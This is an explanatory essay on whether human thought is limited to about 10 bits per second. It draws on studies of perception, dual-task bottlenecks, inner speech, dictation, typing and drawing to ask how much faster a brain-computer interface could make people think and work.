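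It also means that the same fingers can have a different rate in a different task. A pianist, unlike a typist, conveys information by how hard each finger lands. If a pianist plays 10 notes a second, each at any of eight levels of loudness, the choice of loudness could add 3 bits per note, or 30 bits per second. The real figure would be much lower, because the loudness of one note depends on the notes around it, much as the letters in a word depend on one another. None of the studies in the survey measured a pianist, and Zheng and Meister acknowledge that they left out activities such as dancing and dreaming, whose throughput would be hard to define.

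The figure of 10 bits per second therefore comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. Much of what people do with an AI, such as typing a question or choosing between two answers, fits that description well enough. Sketching a building for the AI fits less well, because it is hard to say in advance which wobbles in the line matter.

### A billion bits coming in

Zheng and Meister's figure for the senses comes mostly from the eye. They start with a single cone, one of the cells that people use to see in daylight. Its voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts, with random fluctuations of about 1 millivolt, and it can change about 20 times a second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, turns these numbers into bits:

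20 × log₂(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second

The roughly 6 million cones in one eye together take in 1.6 billion bits per second. Rounding that to 1 billion and dividing it by the 10 bits per second that people put out through behaviour gives 100 million, a ratio Zheng and Meister call the "sifting number". Meister told The Transmitter that it is the largest unexplained number in brain science.

About a million nerve fibres carry signals from the eye to the brain. At 50 spikes a second each and 2 bits per spike, they could carry at most 100 million bits per second, so the retina has already reduced the signal at least tenfold. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, based on recordings from guinea pigs, that the human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second. That is about a million times the information rate of human behaviour.

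These figures for the eye are also capacities. Zheng and Meister explain in an appendix that a cell carries its full capacity only if the light reaching it varies quickly and over a wide range, so someone looking at a blank wall receives far less than a billion bits per second. The sifting number divides what the eye could carry by what a person actually does, much as Musk compares the capacity of a cable with the words people choose to say. This weakens the ratio, but it doesn't affect the estimate of 10 bits per second for what people do.

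Supplying more data doesn't mean people will use it. A high-definition video stream delivers about 5 million bits per second, but Zheng and Meister think the viewer never extracts more than about 10 bits per second. They also calculate that someone who absorbed 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleeping would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

### Do people take in more than they can report?

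Zheng and Meister argue that many people's sense of seeing far more than 10 bits' worth of detail at a glance is an illusion. People see fine detail and colour well only near the centre of their gaze, but they don't notice this because whatever they turn to look at becomes sharp. Anyone can test this by staring at one letter in a line of print while trying to name the letters further along.

Zheng and Meister found little evidence for photographic memory, which would be a better counterexample. One artist paints detailed cityscapes after a single helicopter ride. Even if he correctly remembered 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, he would have taken in 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or about 4 bits per second. A 1970 report describes someone who could apparently combine two random patterns of 10,000 dots seen on different days, which would require about 100 bits per second. Zheng and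 Meister know of no later study that supports the report.

People might also absorb information without being aware of it. Zheng and Meister discuss experiments in which kittens were raised surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly rewired itself. The kittens saw edges within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, so even by adjusting perfectly, the brain would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. But this calculation covers a single fact about the kittens' surroundings, and a growing brain may pick up many such facts at once. Zheng and Meister accept that some unconscious route could get round the limit, but say that nobody has convincingly proposed one.

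The letter test isn't conclusive either, because a person could see a detail and forget it before reporting it. But a detail she forgets that quickly and can't use in any decision wouldn't help her think.

### Walking, standing and posture

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski published *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, a comment on the survey, in Nature Neuroscience in 2025. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, it argues that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei had already told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He called Zheng and Meister's argument "pretty airtight" for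 conscious tasks.

The two sides disagree less than the title suggests. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast signals from the senses and to the muscles, from an "inner brain", which makes decisions, and they claim the low rate only for the inner brain. The dispute is over whether a person's throughput should include the work of staying upright. That matters to anyone designing a robotic leg, which has to react to a stumble before its owner has thought about it, but counting that work doesn't mean a person has more to tell an AI.

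Paradromics' figure of 465 bits per second for the body's posture comes from Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The figure assumes that every position of every joint group is equally likely at every moment, just as counting English at 4.7 bits a letter assumes that all 26 letters are equally likely. But when someone is sitting and chatting, each joint group might have a 95% chance of staying where it is in any tenth of a second, and otherwise move to one of two neighbouring positions. Each update would then carry about 0.34 bits per joint group, and the total would fall to 47 bits per second.

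Angle writes that if human behaviour really runs at under 100 bits per second, a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything the person wants to do over a 1959 telephone modem. His objection is about experience, and he doesn't use his figure to argue that people think faster than Zheng and Meister say. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and into the right hoop when a dog does. Each picture calls for a one-bit decision, so a paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw. The player would complete the task but miss the fun of playing, and Angle thinks people with disabilities deserve implants that restore more than the decision.

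This is a good reason to build high-bandwidth implants for people who have lost their sight or movement, but it doesn't give us reason to expect the implants to speed up thought. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* makes a stronger claim, that people whose conscious decisions ran at only 10 bits per second couldn't manage even simple daily tasks. Its example is a pianist who reads the score, listens, and works the pedals all at once. It says this takes far more than 10 bits per second, but gives no calculation. Much of piano playing is practised movement, which doesn't require a new decision for every muscle.

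### What the rate leaves out about thinking

Some of the other disagreements do concern deliberate thought, such as whether speech runs at 13 or 39 bits per second and whether people can raise their rate when a task demands it, as Lam and Zénon found. But the disputed rates differ only by a factor of a few. Even at 50 bits per second, the highest rate in Zheng and Meister's table, a person would use 1/20,000 of the megabit per second that Musk hopes Neuralink will reach.

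It matters more whether people think faster than they can act. Throughput doesn't measure this directly, because it counts the choices people make and not the thinking behind them. That thinking can be long even when the decision is only one bit, as in Angle's joking example of Hamlet's soliloquy.

Zheng and Meister try to measure thought more directly with Twenty Questions. If the guesser usually wins, the other player must have picked something from about a million possibilities, which is about 20 bits. They allow a few seconds for the choice, so they put the speed of thinking at 10 bits per second or less. But the few seconds are a rough estimate. They also count only the final choice, so if the player considered a violin and a volcano before settling on a penguin, the calculation leaves out the first two.

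In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador suggests that conscious thought has a natural speed limit that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass". The survey alone can't establish this because, as Jiang points out, its estimates come from people using their natural bodies. To find out whether thought itself runs faster than these estimates, we would need evidence on whether people have their next words or choices ready before their mouths and hands can deliver them.

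## Is the limit in the hands and mouth or in the mind?

A typist may be limited by how fast she can think of sentences or by how fast she can type them, and her output looks the same either way. Psychologists can tell the two cases apart by giving people another way to respond. If her fingers are the limit, she should get much more done when she can also answer with her eyes or voice.

### What happens when two signals come close together

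Yue, Newton and Marois (2025), in *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking*, gave 26 people two tasks in a brain scanner. In one, they looked at a different place on the screen for each of eight sounds. In the other, they pressed a different button for each of eight colours. Either task alone took a little over a second. When the two signals came 1.5 seconds apart, people answered the later one in 1,072 milliseconds, about as fast as when they did that task alone. When the signals came 300 milliseconds apart, the later answer took 1,607 milliseconds, although the earlier answer was only 32 milliseconds slower than with the 1.5-second gap.

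Psychologists call this kind of delay the psychological refractory period. It appears even though the eyes and fingers can move independently. Each answer was a choice among eight options, worth 3 bits, and people doing one task alone answered at about 2.8 bits per second. When the signals came 300 milliseconds apart, people made two choices, worth 6 bits, in about 1.9 seconds, or 3.1 bits per second. Answering with a second part of the body raised their rate by only about 12%.

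The usual explanation is a central bottleneck, a limit on how many decisions the mind can make at once. The psychologist Harold Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, compares it to a bank with a single teller. Suppose the sound comes first:

1. The person hears the sound and starts choosing where to look.
2. The colour appears. She recognises it straight away but can't choose a button yet, much as a bank customer can fill in a deposit slip while he queues but can't deposit anything.
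3. She settles on a place to look, which frees the teller.
4. She chooses a button while her eyes are already moving.
5. She presses it, about half a second later than she would have if there had been no sound.

The analogy also predicts which delays should spread. A customer who dawdles at the window holds up the people behind him, but one who stops to count his money after leaving the window doesn't. Pashler and Christian had people respond to one signal with either one keypress or three, and to another signal by speaking. Making three keypresses instead of one took 489 milliseconds longer, but it delayed the spoken answer by only 64 milliseconds. When other experimenters made the earlier choice harder by adding options, both answers slowed.

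Pashler also tested something closer to typing. People pressed keys in response to runs of ten letters, and sometimes they could see the next letter before responding to the current one, as a copy typist can. With this preview, making the letters harder to see no longer slowed them down, but making the right key harder to choose slowed the run by the full extra choosing time. If their fingers had been the limit, they should have been able to do some of that choosing while waiting for their fingers to finish the previous key press, so the run would have slowed by less.

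The body does sometimes slow people down. People who are partway through a series of keypresses with one hand usually finish it before responding with the other hand or a foot. But experimenters have found the basic delay with hand and voice, hand and eye, hand and foot, and voice and foot, so it can't come from any one pair of body parts.

The brain scans support the idea of a queue. Yue and colleagues took an image every fifth of a second and used software to work out which sound or colour the person was dealing with. The hearing areas processed a second sound without waiting for the first task to finish. In a network of frontal and parietal areas used for many demanding tasks, information about the second task peaked about 0.7 seconds later than when people did that task alone. The motor areas for the hands and eyes also seemed to help choose the response as well as carry it out. The mind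 and the hands therefore don't correspond to neatly separate parts of the brain, and an implant in the motor cortex may be recording a decision that is still being made.

All of these tasks end in a movement, but much thinking doesn't. Pashler reports that in some informal studies, silently subtracting seven over and over from a starting number interfered "dramatically" with choosing responses in another task. He also found that retrieving a memorised word has to wait while a person chooses a response in another task. He therefore suggests that silent thought "may" depend on the same limited process as choosing responses.

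### Does practice remove the delay?

In *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (2001), Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues set out to show that the bottleneck isn't permanent. Students heard a tone and saw a letter O at the same moment. They said "one", "two" or "three" for a low, medium or high tone, and pressed one of three keys to show where the O had appeared. Earlier experimenters had usually told people to answer one signal first, but these students could answer in any order and earned bonuses for speed.

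Early in training, doing both tasks at once slowed the spoken answers by 121 milliseconds and the keypresses by 46. After about 2,000 trials of each task, the delays had fallen to 11 and 4 milliseconds, too small to distinguish from zero. When Schumacher and colleagues then told the same students to prioritize the tone, the delay came back. They concluded that people often make decisions one at a time because of instructions or caution rather than because they have to.

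Defenders of the bottleneck replied that pressing the key directly below an O is so natural that people may hardly need to choose it. The keypresses also took only 283 milliseconds, against 456 for the spoken answers, so the students may usually have finished one choice before they began the other.

Schumacher and colleagues therefore scrambled the keys, which made the two tasks about equally slow, and trained 11 new people. Five ended up with almost no delay, two had a moderate delay, and the other four were still about 170 milliseconds slower when they did both tasks together. This is the best evidence that some people can avoid the bottleneck, but it comes from five people.

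Other trained groups kept a large delay. *Individual differences effects on the psychological refractory period* reports that in the last training session people still took 588 milliseconds to give their second answer when the signals were 15 milliseconds apart, compared with 372 when they were a second apart. The half of the group with the smaller delays averaged 93 milliseconds and the other half 338. Practice can also help without letting people make two decisions at once. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* supports the idea that people learn to load the instructions for both tasks into memory more efficiently at the start of each trial, but also allows for some overlap between decisions.

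A recent study of brain waves suggests that a person doing two tasks may order the steps differently from one moment to the next. *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference* (den Otter, Dame and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed recordings from 24 people who pressed a key to name a colour and then did the same for the pitch of a tone. It estimated when each person took in a signal, decided on a response and made it. When the signals came 300 milliseconds apart, the steps occurred in six different orders, and people switched between them. Den Otter and colleagues think this rules out a fixed bottleneck. But in several of the six orders, the only overlap was that people took in the tone before they had finished with the colour, which the bank analogy allows. The analysis also doesn't show whether two decisions ran side by side, because it only estimates when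 each one began.

Even if practice does remove the delay for some people, that may not help much with a brain link. The successful students had spent six sessions practicing with three tones and four positions of a letter. Someone working with an AI mostly faces new questions, so she can't rehearse the answers thousands of times.

### Working memory and chess

People can also keep only a few things in mind at once, in what psychologists call working memory. In 1956 George Miller put its capacity at about seven items, and in 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that it is nearer four when people can't rehearse or group them. An item can be a group of familiar things, as the letters F, B and I are to anyone who knows the agency. But someone who received a hundred unfamiliar facts in a second could still compare only a few of them at a time.

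Working memory might also explain some of the low rates in memory contests and speedcubing. Zheng and Meister checked this by comparing a blindfolded cuber, who has to remember the cube for about 10 seconds, with a card memoriser, who has to remember the pack for 5 minutes. The card memoriser's rate was higher, by less than a factor of two, so keeping information for longer evidently doesn't slow people down much. But both had to get the information into memory, and that step could be the slow one. Zheng and Meister admit that it is hard to measure perception without requiring people to remember something for at least a few seconds.

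They also point to chess, where a player who could explore a hundred lines of play at once would have a huge advantage. Players have therefore had a strong reason to learn how, yet according to research on the psychology of chess, even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

Much of what psychologists know about how chess players think comes from asking them to think aloud while they choose a move, as the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot did in the 1940s. A player can describe only one line at a time, even if he is weighing others at the same time. Strong players also often see a good move almost at once, and they can't always say how they found it. So there is good evidence that deliberate calculation is serial, but weaker evidence that the process suggesting which moves to calculate is serial too.

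### Would faster hands help a speedcuber?

Zheng and Meister use speedcubing to argue that the mind and body are well matched. Tommy Cherry inspected a cube for 5.5 seconds, then solved it blindfolded in about 7.3 seconds. They say that other blindfolded cubers also split their time about equally between inspecting and solving. If the hands were a serious limit, we would expect the inspection to be much shorter than the solve.

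This is good evidence against an enormous gap between mind and hands, but not against a modest one. Suppose all 7.3 seconds of the solve went on moving the fingers, and a perfect link could turn the cube instantly. By Amdahl's law, Cherry would finish 2.3 times faster. That is an upper limit, because he also has to recall what he saw and work out which moves to make. It would be a big improvement for a cuber, but it is far smaller than the thousandfold or millionfold improvements that people hope for from a brain link.

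### The "Musk illusion"

Many people feel that far more goes on in their heads than they could ever say, a feeling Zheng and Meister call the "Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person could have any one of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, different thoughts in the next second. She will have only one of them, but because each is available, she feels as though she has them all at once.

Someone who has lived in the same town for years might feel that she has the whole place in her head. But when asked about the bakery door and the station clock, she pictures them one after another. Zheng and Meister compare this feeling with the illusion of seeing a whole room in sharp detail. Meister told Scientific American that people also have nothing to compare their minds with, since "there's no way to step outside ourselves".

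The illusion would explain why people believe in a rich stream of hidden thought even if there isn't one, but it doesn't show that there isn't. The woman knows a great deal about her town, and describing it all would take her days. Zheng and Meister claim that she can't think about it all at once, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments like those on the psychological refractory period.

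### Why would the mind do one thing at a time?

A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to explain the limit. Zheng and Meister cite a simulated circuit of 2,000 neurons that makes simple decisions much as monkeys do, and hundreds of copies would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. A fruit fly can fly, court and fight with fewer than 200,000 neurons. The human prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains.

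They suggest that the cause is evolutionary. The earliest animals with nervous systems probably used them to steer towards food and away from danger. An animal can go in only one direction at a time, so it needs to make only one such decision at a time. Humans may now use this old steering system to move between ideas. One hint of this is that memory champions often remember a list by imagining a walk through a familiar neighbourhood and leaving an item at each stop.

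Zheng and Meister's account is plausible but hard to test. An animal that could weigh two escape routes at once would surely benefit, even though it could take only one. They acknowledge that their account doesn't explain which feature of the brain's wiring limits us to one train of thought at a time.

Jiang adds an argument about timing, based on work by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki and others. Mammal brains vary several thousandfold in volume, yet their electrical rhythms have similar frequencies. Signals travel further in a large brain, but a few thick, fast nerve fibres may make up for the distance. Buzsáki suggests that muscles may explain the similar frequencies. The proteins that make muscles contract are much the same in all mammals, so commands have to reach the muscles within similar windows of time, whatever the brain's size. If the brain's timing evolved to suit a body, a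 stream of intentions thousands of times faster than the body would need a kind of timing that no mammal has.

But a steady rhythm doesn't determine how much a brain can do in each cycle. Mice and people share many of these rhythms, yet people do much more thinking. Jiang offers the argument only as an intuition about why the gains from a brain link might level off.

The neurologist Mijail Serruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, compares people with bonobos. The two species have similar eyes, ears and hands, and he thinks their vocal tracts can make a similar range of sounds. But people have a more elaborate prefrontal cortex and brain circuits specialised for language. Serruya concludes that even a perfect Neuralink would not make a bonobo think like a person.

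Serruya is probably right about the bonobo, but his example shows only that a good channel isn't enough to produce human thought. People already have human brains, so a slow channel could still limit them even if it doesn't limit a bonobo. Brains explain most of the difference in Serruya's comparison, while communication explains most of it in Tim Urban's comparison about the baby from 50,000 BC. Neither comparison shows what a modern adult would gain from more bits per second.

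Another proposal is that people struggle to do two things at once because the brain uses the same circuits for many tasks. Sharing circuits would let learning one task help with others, but two tasks that need the same circuits at the same time would interfere. *Stimulating prefrontal cortex facilitates training transfer by increasing representational overlap* describes this hypothesis and notes that when training makes multitasking easier, the brain activity for the two tasks also overlaps less. This would fit the students who learned to do without the queue. If the hypothesis is right, a device that removed the bottleneck might also make people worse at applying what they know to new problems.

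None of these explanations is well established. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that although hundreds of experiments have shown that the bottleneck lies in choosing a response, hardly anyone has tried to explain why choosing should be harder to do in parallel than seeing or moving. Until someone explains this, we can't rule out that an implant could get around the bottleneck.

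### Could a faster stream of thought be hidden?

The best reply to all this evidence is Jiang's point that it comes from people using their natural bodies. The students in the experiments pressed keys and spoke, and the cuber turned a cube, so a faster stream of plans or meanings could have gone unnoticed.

Some mental work runs in parallel. Pashler found that people can search a display for a letter while choosing a response to a tone, with almost no loss of accuracy. A brain link might pick up plenty of this activity. But recognising a letter is very different from forming an opinion about a lease, and only finished thoughts, like that opinion, would need a faster output. A convincing test would be whether someone could use an implant to make new decisions much faster than anyone can by speaking or typing, and still stand by them afterwards.

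Inner speech, the words people say silently to themselves, doesn't need the mouth, so its speed might help show where the limit is, but estimates of that speed vary widely. In 1962 the psychologist Thomas Landauer timed people going through familiar sequences such as the alphabet, aloud and silently, and found that both took about the same time. Rodney Korba, in *The Rate of Inner Speech* (1990), estimated a rate equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute, over 25 times the pace of ordinary conversation.

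Landauer and Korba measured different things. Landauer's volunteers had to go through every item, so they couldn't abbreviate. Korba timed people as they solved problems in their heads, and compared that time with the number of words they needed to spell out their reasoning in full. Someone who notices an empty fridge might think just "milk", which takes a fraction of a second. To explain the thought to someone else, she might say "We've run out of milk, so I should stop at the shop on the way home." Counting all 16 words makes her inner speech seem very fast, although she thought only one of them.

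Korba's figure may still reflect how much a short thought can mean to the person who has it. But people have to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards, and they may add steps they never went through. Landauer's figure is more trustworthy for silent recitation, but reciting the alphabet takes hardly any thought. Both methods also depend on people's reports of what they did in their heads, since nobody else can hear when a silent word begins or ends.

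Even if we took 4,000 words a minute literally, that would be about 330 bits per second at one bit per character. Speech would then be slowing people down by a factor of more than 25, which would be a strong reason to want a brain link, but a link far slower than a megabit per second would be enough.

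## Do people think faster when they can write, speak or draw faster?

In 2017, a commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong argued that Musk is wrong to think input and output limit people in general. If slow output held people back, they should finish their work much sooner with a faster way of writing, speaking or drawing. But someone who types 100 words a minute can type 40,000 words, the length of a short novel, in 400 minutes, and writing the novel takes far longer than that. The commenter added that input and output do limit some tasks, and that a brain-computer interface might help with those.

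### How much of writing a novel is typing?

Suppose the author works on the book for 400 hours. Typing the finished text takes 6 hours and 40 minutes of that, or 1.7%. With a link that got her words out instantly, she would still need more than 393 hours, so by Amdahl's law she would be only 1.02 times as fast. If she typed at 51 words a minute, the average in the Finnish typing study, the same link would make her 1.03 times as fast.

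This estimate includes each word of the finished book only once, but novelists delete and rewrite a great deal. If the author typed ten words for every one she kept, typing would take 67 of the 400 hours, and a perfect link would make her 1.2 times as fast. Most writers would be glad of that, but it is far less than the speedup Musk has in mind.

She would also be planning during some of those 67 hours, so a perfect link would save fewer than that. But if a scene appeared on the page as soon as she thought of it, she might try five versions instead of one and write a better book in the same 400 hours.

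The 400 hours are a guess, and nobody has timed novelists with and without a perfect link. But psychologists have timed people writing shorter texts with faster and slower tools.

### Dictating business letters

*Writing, dictating, and speaking letters* (1978), by John Gould, a psychologist at IBM, and Stephen Boies, reports that beginners learned within a few hours to dictate letters as fast and as well as they wrote them by hand, though they didn't believe they had done so well. In the 1970s, when many managers dictated their letters, people commonly assumed that dictation took a long time to learn but was then much faster than writing. Planning took about two-thirds of the time, whichever method the participants used.

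Beginners might have been bad at dictation, so Gould gave the same tasks to eight business executives with years of practice (*How experts dictate*, 1978). The executives were 20 to 65% faster when they dictated than when they wrote by hand, although the top speeds of speech and handwriting would have allowed them to be about 500% faster. Part of the difference came from their handwriting, since they wrote letters a little more slowly than the beginners did. They dictated routine letters about 20% faster than beginners, but complex letters no faster. Gould concluded that composing is the fundamental skill and that the method matters much less.

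Amdahl's law gives a similar result. If planning takes two-thirds of the time and dictation makes the other third six times as fast, the whole letter gets done a little under 40% faster, which is well within the executives' range. A perfect link, which would reduce that third to zero, would make them 1.5 times as fast.

But the formula assumes that planning takes the same number of minutes with either method, and Gould's results suggest that it doesn't. If planning takes two-thirds of the time with both pen and dictation, and dictation is faster overall, then planning must be faster with dictation too. Gould saw a bigger effect in later experiments, in which 12 people either wrote letters or spoke them. Speaking took 35 to 75% as long as writing, and the spoken and written letters got similar ratings for effectiveness. Ten IBM professionals took 50% longer to compose letters with the text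 editors of the time than by hand, and they still spent two-thirds of the time planning, so their planning took longer too.

This is the best evidence that faster output can speed up thinking. Someone who writes slowly may forget what she was going to say and have to work it out again. If so, a faster channel would save her mental work. But people may also plan less when they speak, because they expect a listener to forgive a clumsy sentence. They could save that time when writing by hand too, by taking less care over the letter.

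### Making up a sentence on a phone

Foley, Casiez and Vogel (2020), in *Comparing Smartphone Speech Recognition and Touchscreen Typing for Composition and Transcription*, had 28 people make up short sentences on a phone, typing some and dictating others. Each sentence had to combine three pictures, such as a boy, a boat and a cat. One person wrote, "The boy's cat was afraid of going in a boat." On a later day, the participants copied sentences by both methods, half of them their own and half other people's.

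| Average time per sentence | Typing | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| Making up a sentence | 29.2 seconds | 20.8 seconds |
| Copying a sentence | 16.9 seconds | 9.3 seconds |
| Extra time for making it up | 12.3 seconds | 11.6 seconds |

When people made up their own sentences, they spoke at 117 words a minute and typed at 35 once they had started. But speaking cut the total time by only 29%, because they waited 11 seconds before they began to speak and only 5.3 seconds before they began to type. A typist can start with half a sentence in mind and work out the rest while typing. Several people said that speaking took more mental effort because they had to think of the whole sentence first.

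Having to make up the sentence added about 12 seconds whether people typed or spoke. So in this experiment faster output did not make people think faster, and the time saved came almost entirely from the output itself. That seems to conflict with Gould's letters, where planning sped up along with the output. The length of the text may explain the difference, because people are more likely to lose track of what they want to say in a letter than in a single sentence.

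If a perfect link removed all the time copying takes, people would make up these sentences 2.4 times as fast as by typing and 1.8 times as fast as by speaking. That is a large gain, but a phone keyboard is slow and the sentences needed little thought. The limit for typing at ordinary computers is also about 2.4 times, because RemNote's *Keyboarding Performance and Analysis* gives average speeds of 33 words a minute for copying and 19 for composing.

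Of the 28 people, 27 preferred speech for copying, but for composing, 14 preferred typing and 12 preferred speech. Some felt awkward talking to a phone, which a silent brain link would solve. Others liked being able to change a sentence as they typed it, and a link that quickly transmitted finished sentences wouldn't let them do that.

An older experiment shows that easy editing matters. In *Experiments with a Full-Speed Speech-Driven Word Processor* (Murray, Arnott and colleagues, 1990), people composed documents by talking to a simulated word processor. Only 38% of the words they spoke reached the final document, and they all rated the system worse than writing. Many dictated just one or two words at a time, even though the system could take words much faster. Murray and colleagues suspected that people slowed down to avoid having to make corrections, which were awkward.

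### Where writers pause

Keystroke records can show when writers stop to think. In *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018) recorded the keystrokes of 463 American eighth-graders, aged about 13, as they copied an article, drafted an essay and later edited it.

When copying, the pupils typed rather slowly and made few long pauses except between words, probably to look back at the article. When drafting, they typed more fluently but paused for longer between words and sentences, and often deleted what they had just written. When editing, they spent very little time typing and made very long pauses before jumping to another part of the text.

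If typing speed had been the main limit, the pupils would seldom have paused. Their pauses in drafting tended to come at the beginnings of words, as did the wrong guesses of Shannon's volunteer. Pauses are an inexact measure of thinking, because a pupil may daydream during a pause or keep thinking while typing. But a link that made keystrokes instant would leave most of the long pauses in place.

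### Slowing typists down

Researchers can't yet make typing instant, but they can easily slow it down. In *Disfluency Effects on Lexical Selection*, Medimorec, Young and Risko gave 200 university students 50 minutes to write an essay about mobile phones in schools. For some of the students, software forced a gap of at least a tenth of a second between keystrokes. This raised the average time between letters from 223 to 302 milliseconds, or by 35%.

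The students with the slow keyboard wrote 7% fewer words, 551 on average instead of 594. Graders who didn't know which keyboard a student had used gave the two groups nearly the same marks, 4.19 and 4.24 on a six-point scale.

By these figures, students spent roughly a quarter of the 50 minutes typing. An essay of 594 words has about 3,400 characters, including spaces, which take about 12.5 minutes to type at 223 milliseconds each. If typing took 35% longer, students should write about 8% fewer words, close to the 7% drop that Medimorec and colleagues found. By the same estimate, students would write 1.3 times as fast if typing took no time. The estimate leaves out words that students typed and then deleted. It also assumes that they used the full 50 minutes, although some may have stopped soon after reaching the required 500 words.

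The slow keyboard had a small benefit, as students who used it chose slightly rarer and more varied words. Medimorec and Risko had already found a similar effect in *Effects of Disfluency in Writing*, where students who typed with one hand used a richer vocabulary in two experiments with 50-minute essays (103 and 117 students). They think rare words take longer to come to mind, and that slower typing gives writers time to find them. But they found no consistent effect in a third experiment, with 25-minute essays, and the slow keyboard didn't improve students' marks. So there isn't much reason to slow writers down on purpose.

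The share of time that goes on output varies enormously between kinds of writing:

| What people wrote | Share of the time spent on output | Most that a perfect link could speed it up |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence typed on a phone (Foley and colleagues) | 58% | 2.4 times |
| A letter (*Writing, dictating, and speaking letters*) | about 33% | 1.5 times |
| A student essay (estimated from Medimorec and colleagues) | about 25% | 1.3 times |
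| A novel that takes an assumed 400 hours, with no rewriting | 1.7% | 1.02 times |

The shares come from different ways of counting, so small differences between them mean little. But the trend makes sense, because longer and harder pieces need more thought per word. The phone users spent about 1 second thinking per word, the students about 4 seconds, and the novelist 35.

### Is there a speed above which more speed stops helping?

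A slow enough tool surely harms thinking. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart made this point in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962) by tying a pencil to a brick. He asked what civilisation would be like if people with brains like ours had no writing tool easier to handle than that. He then timed the same seven-word sentence with different tools. It took 7 seconds on a typewriter, 20 seconds with an ordinary pencil and 65 seconds with the brick, or about 94, 33 and 10 words a minute. Writing larger with the brick cut the time to 42 seconds.

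Engelbart thought that people who had only pencils tied to bricks would seldom write out a long calculation or a careful argument. He expected that they would try fewer new ideas and learn more slowly, and that many would give up on difficult subjects. He measured only the effect on writing, so his claims about thinking are a plausible argument rather than an experimental result.

Tests of schoolchildren provide some evidence about slow writers. According to NCES, the US government's education statistics agency, eighth-graders wrote 300 words on a computer in a 2011 national test, compared with 155 on paper. They typed about 30 words a minute. Fourth-graders typed 12, barely faster than Engelbart wrote with a brick tied to his pencil, and those who wrote longer answers got higher scores. But better writers may have more to say, so this doesn't prove that faster typing would have raised anyone's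 score.

Speed seems to matter less among university students. MPI TalkLing, a blog from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, describes a study of timed essay exams in which faster typists tended to write more, and longer answers tended to get higher grades. But the researchers found no direct statistical link between typing speed and exam performance.

This suggests a threshold above the brick's 10 words a minute. The students with the slow keyboard could type about 40 words a minute when they didn't pause, and their essays were as good as those of students who could type 54. So for adults writing essays, the threshold is probably below 40.

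However, the threshold may be better defined by how much attention writing takes than by its speed. Medimorec and Risko describe an experiment in which people handwrote essays in either their usual script or unfamiliar joined-up capitals. Writing in capitals was slower and took more effort, and the essays were worse. The slow keyboard didn't make essays worse, perhaps because students could still type without thinking about their fingers. Medimorec and colleagues checked this in an unpublished experiment with 33 people, who had to respond to sounds while they wrote. Forcing a gap of 100 or even 300 milliseconds between keystrokes didn't slow their responses, so the delay apparently took up little of their attention.

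If attention is what matters, a brain link could help someone who has to concentrate on every letter, even if it were no faster than the tool she uses now. It could also hinder a good typist if controlling it took effort.

Engelbart had a deeper reason to think better tools would help people who already write easily. He expected improvements to build on one another. Someone who can rearrange her notes more easily forms better concepts, which help her find better ways to arrange her notes. He complained that most people pictured only the first improvement. Amdahl's law also covers only that first improvement.

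This is a good argument for better tools, but not especially for a high-bandwidth link, because the machine Engelbart wanted would rearrange symbols on a screen in response to "a minimum amount of information supplied by the human".

In *SRG 4*, a 2014 online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one reader wrote that learning to read and type faster had both proved very useful. Another wrote that a few paragraphs of a good book set off so many new trains of thought that they had to go for an hour's walk. The first reader would probably gain more from a fast link than the second, who already had more material than they could think through.

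### Drawing

Putting ideas on the page takes up a far larger share of the time in drawing than in writing. An author can write "a thousand horsemen came over the hill" in a few seconds because readers imagine the horses, but an illustrator has to draw them. Hand-drawn animation often uses 12 drawings for each second of film, so at 20 minutes a drawing, one minute of film takes 240 hours to draw. If planning that minute took another 24 hours, a link that produced the drawings instantly would cut the total from 264 hours to 24, making the animator 11 times as fast.

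Artists often find out what they want by drawing. An architect who sketches two wings of a house may notice that the gap between them would make a good courtyard. Tim Urban's example of the two-year film instead assumes that the artist has every frame in her head before she draws it. Engelbart counted drawing, even with a stick in sand, among the great advances in human thinking, because it adds to what people can remember and visualise.

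Psychologists have shown that people can see things in a drawing that they can't find in their own mental picture of it. In 1985, Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg briefly showed people a figure that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit. People who had noticed only one of the animals couldn't find the other in their mental picture, but they could when they drew the figure from memory and looked at the drawing. Later experimenters found that some people can find the second animal in their heads if they get the right hints, so a mental picture isn't completely fixed, though it still seems to be a poor substitute for a drawing.

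A mental picture may therefore contain much less than a finished drawing. When the architect pictures a house, she may have decided on the roof and the front door but not on the number of windows. A link couldn't transmit a number she hasn't chosen. Some people also report having no mental pictures at all.

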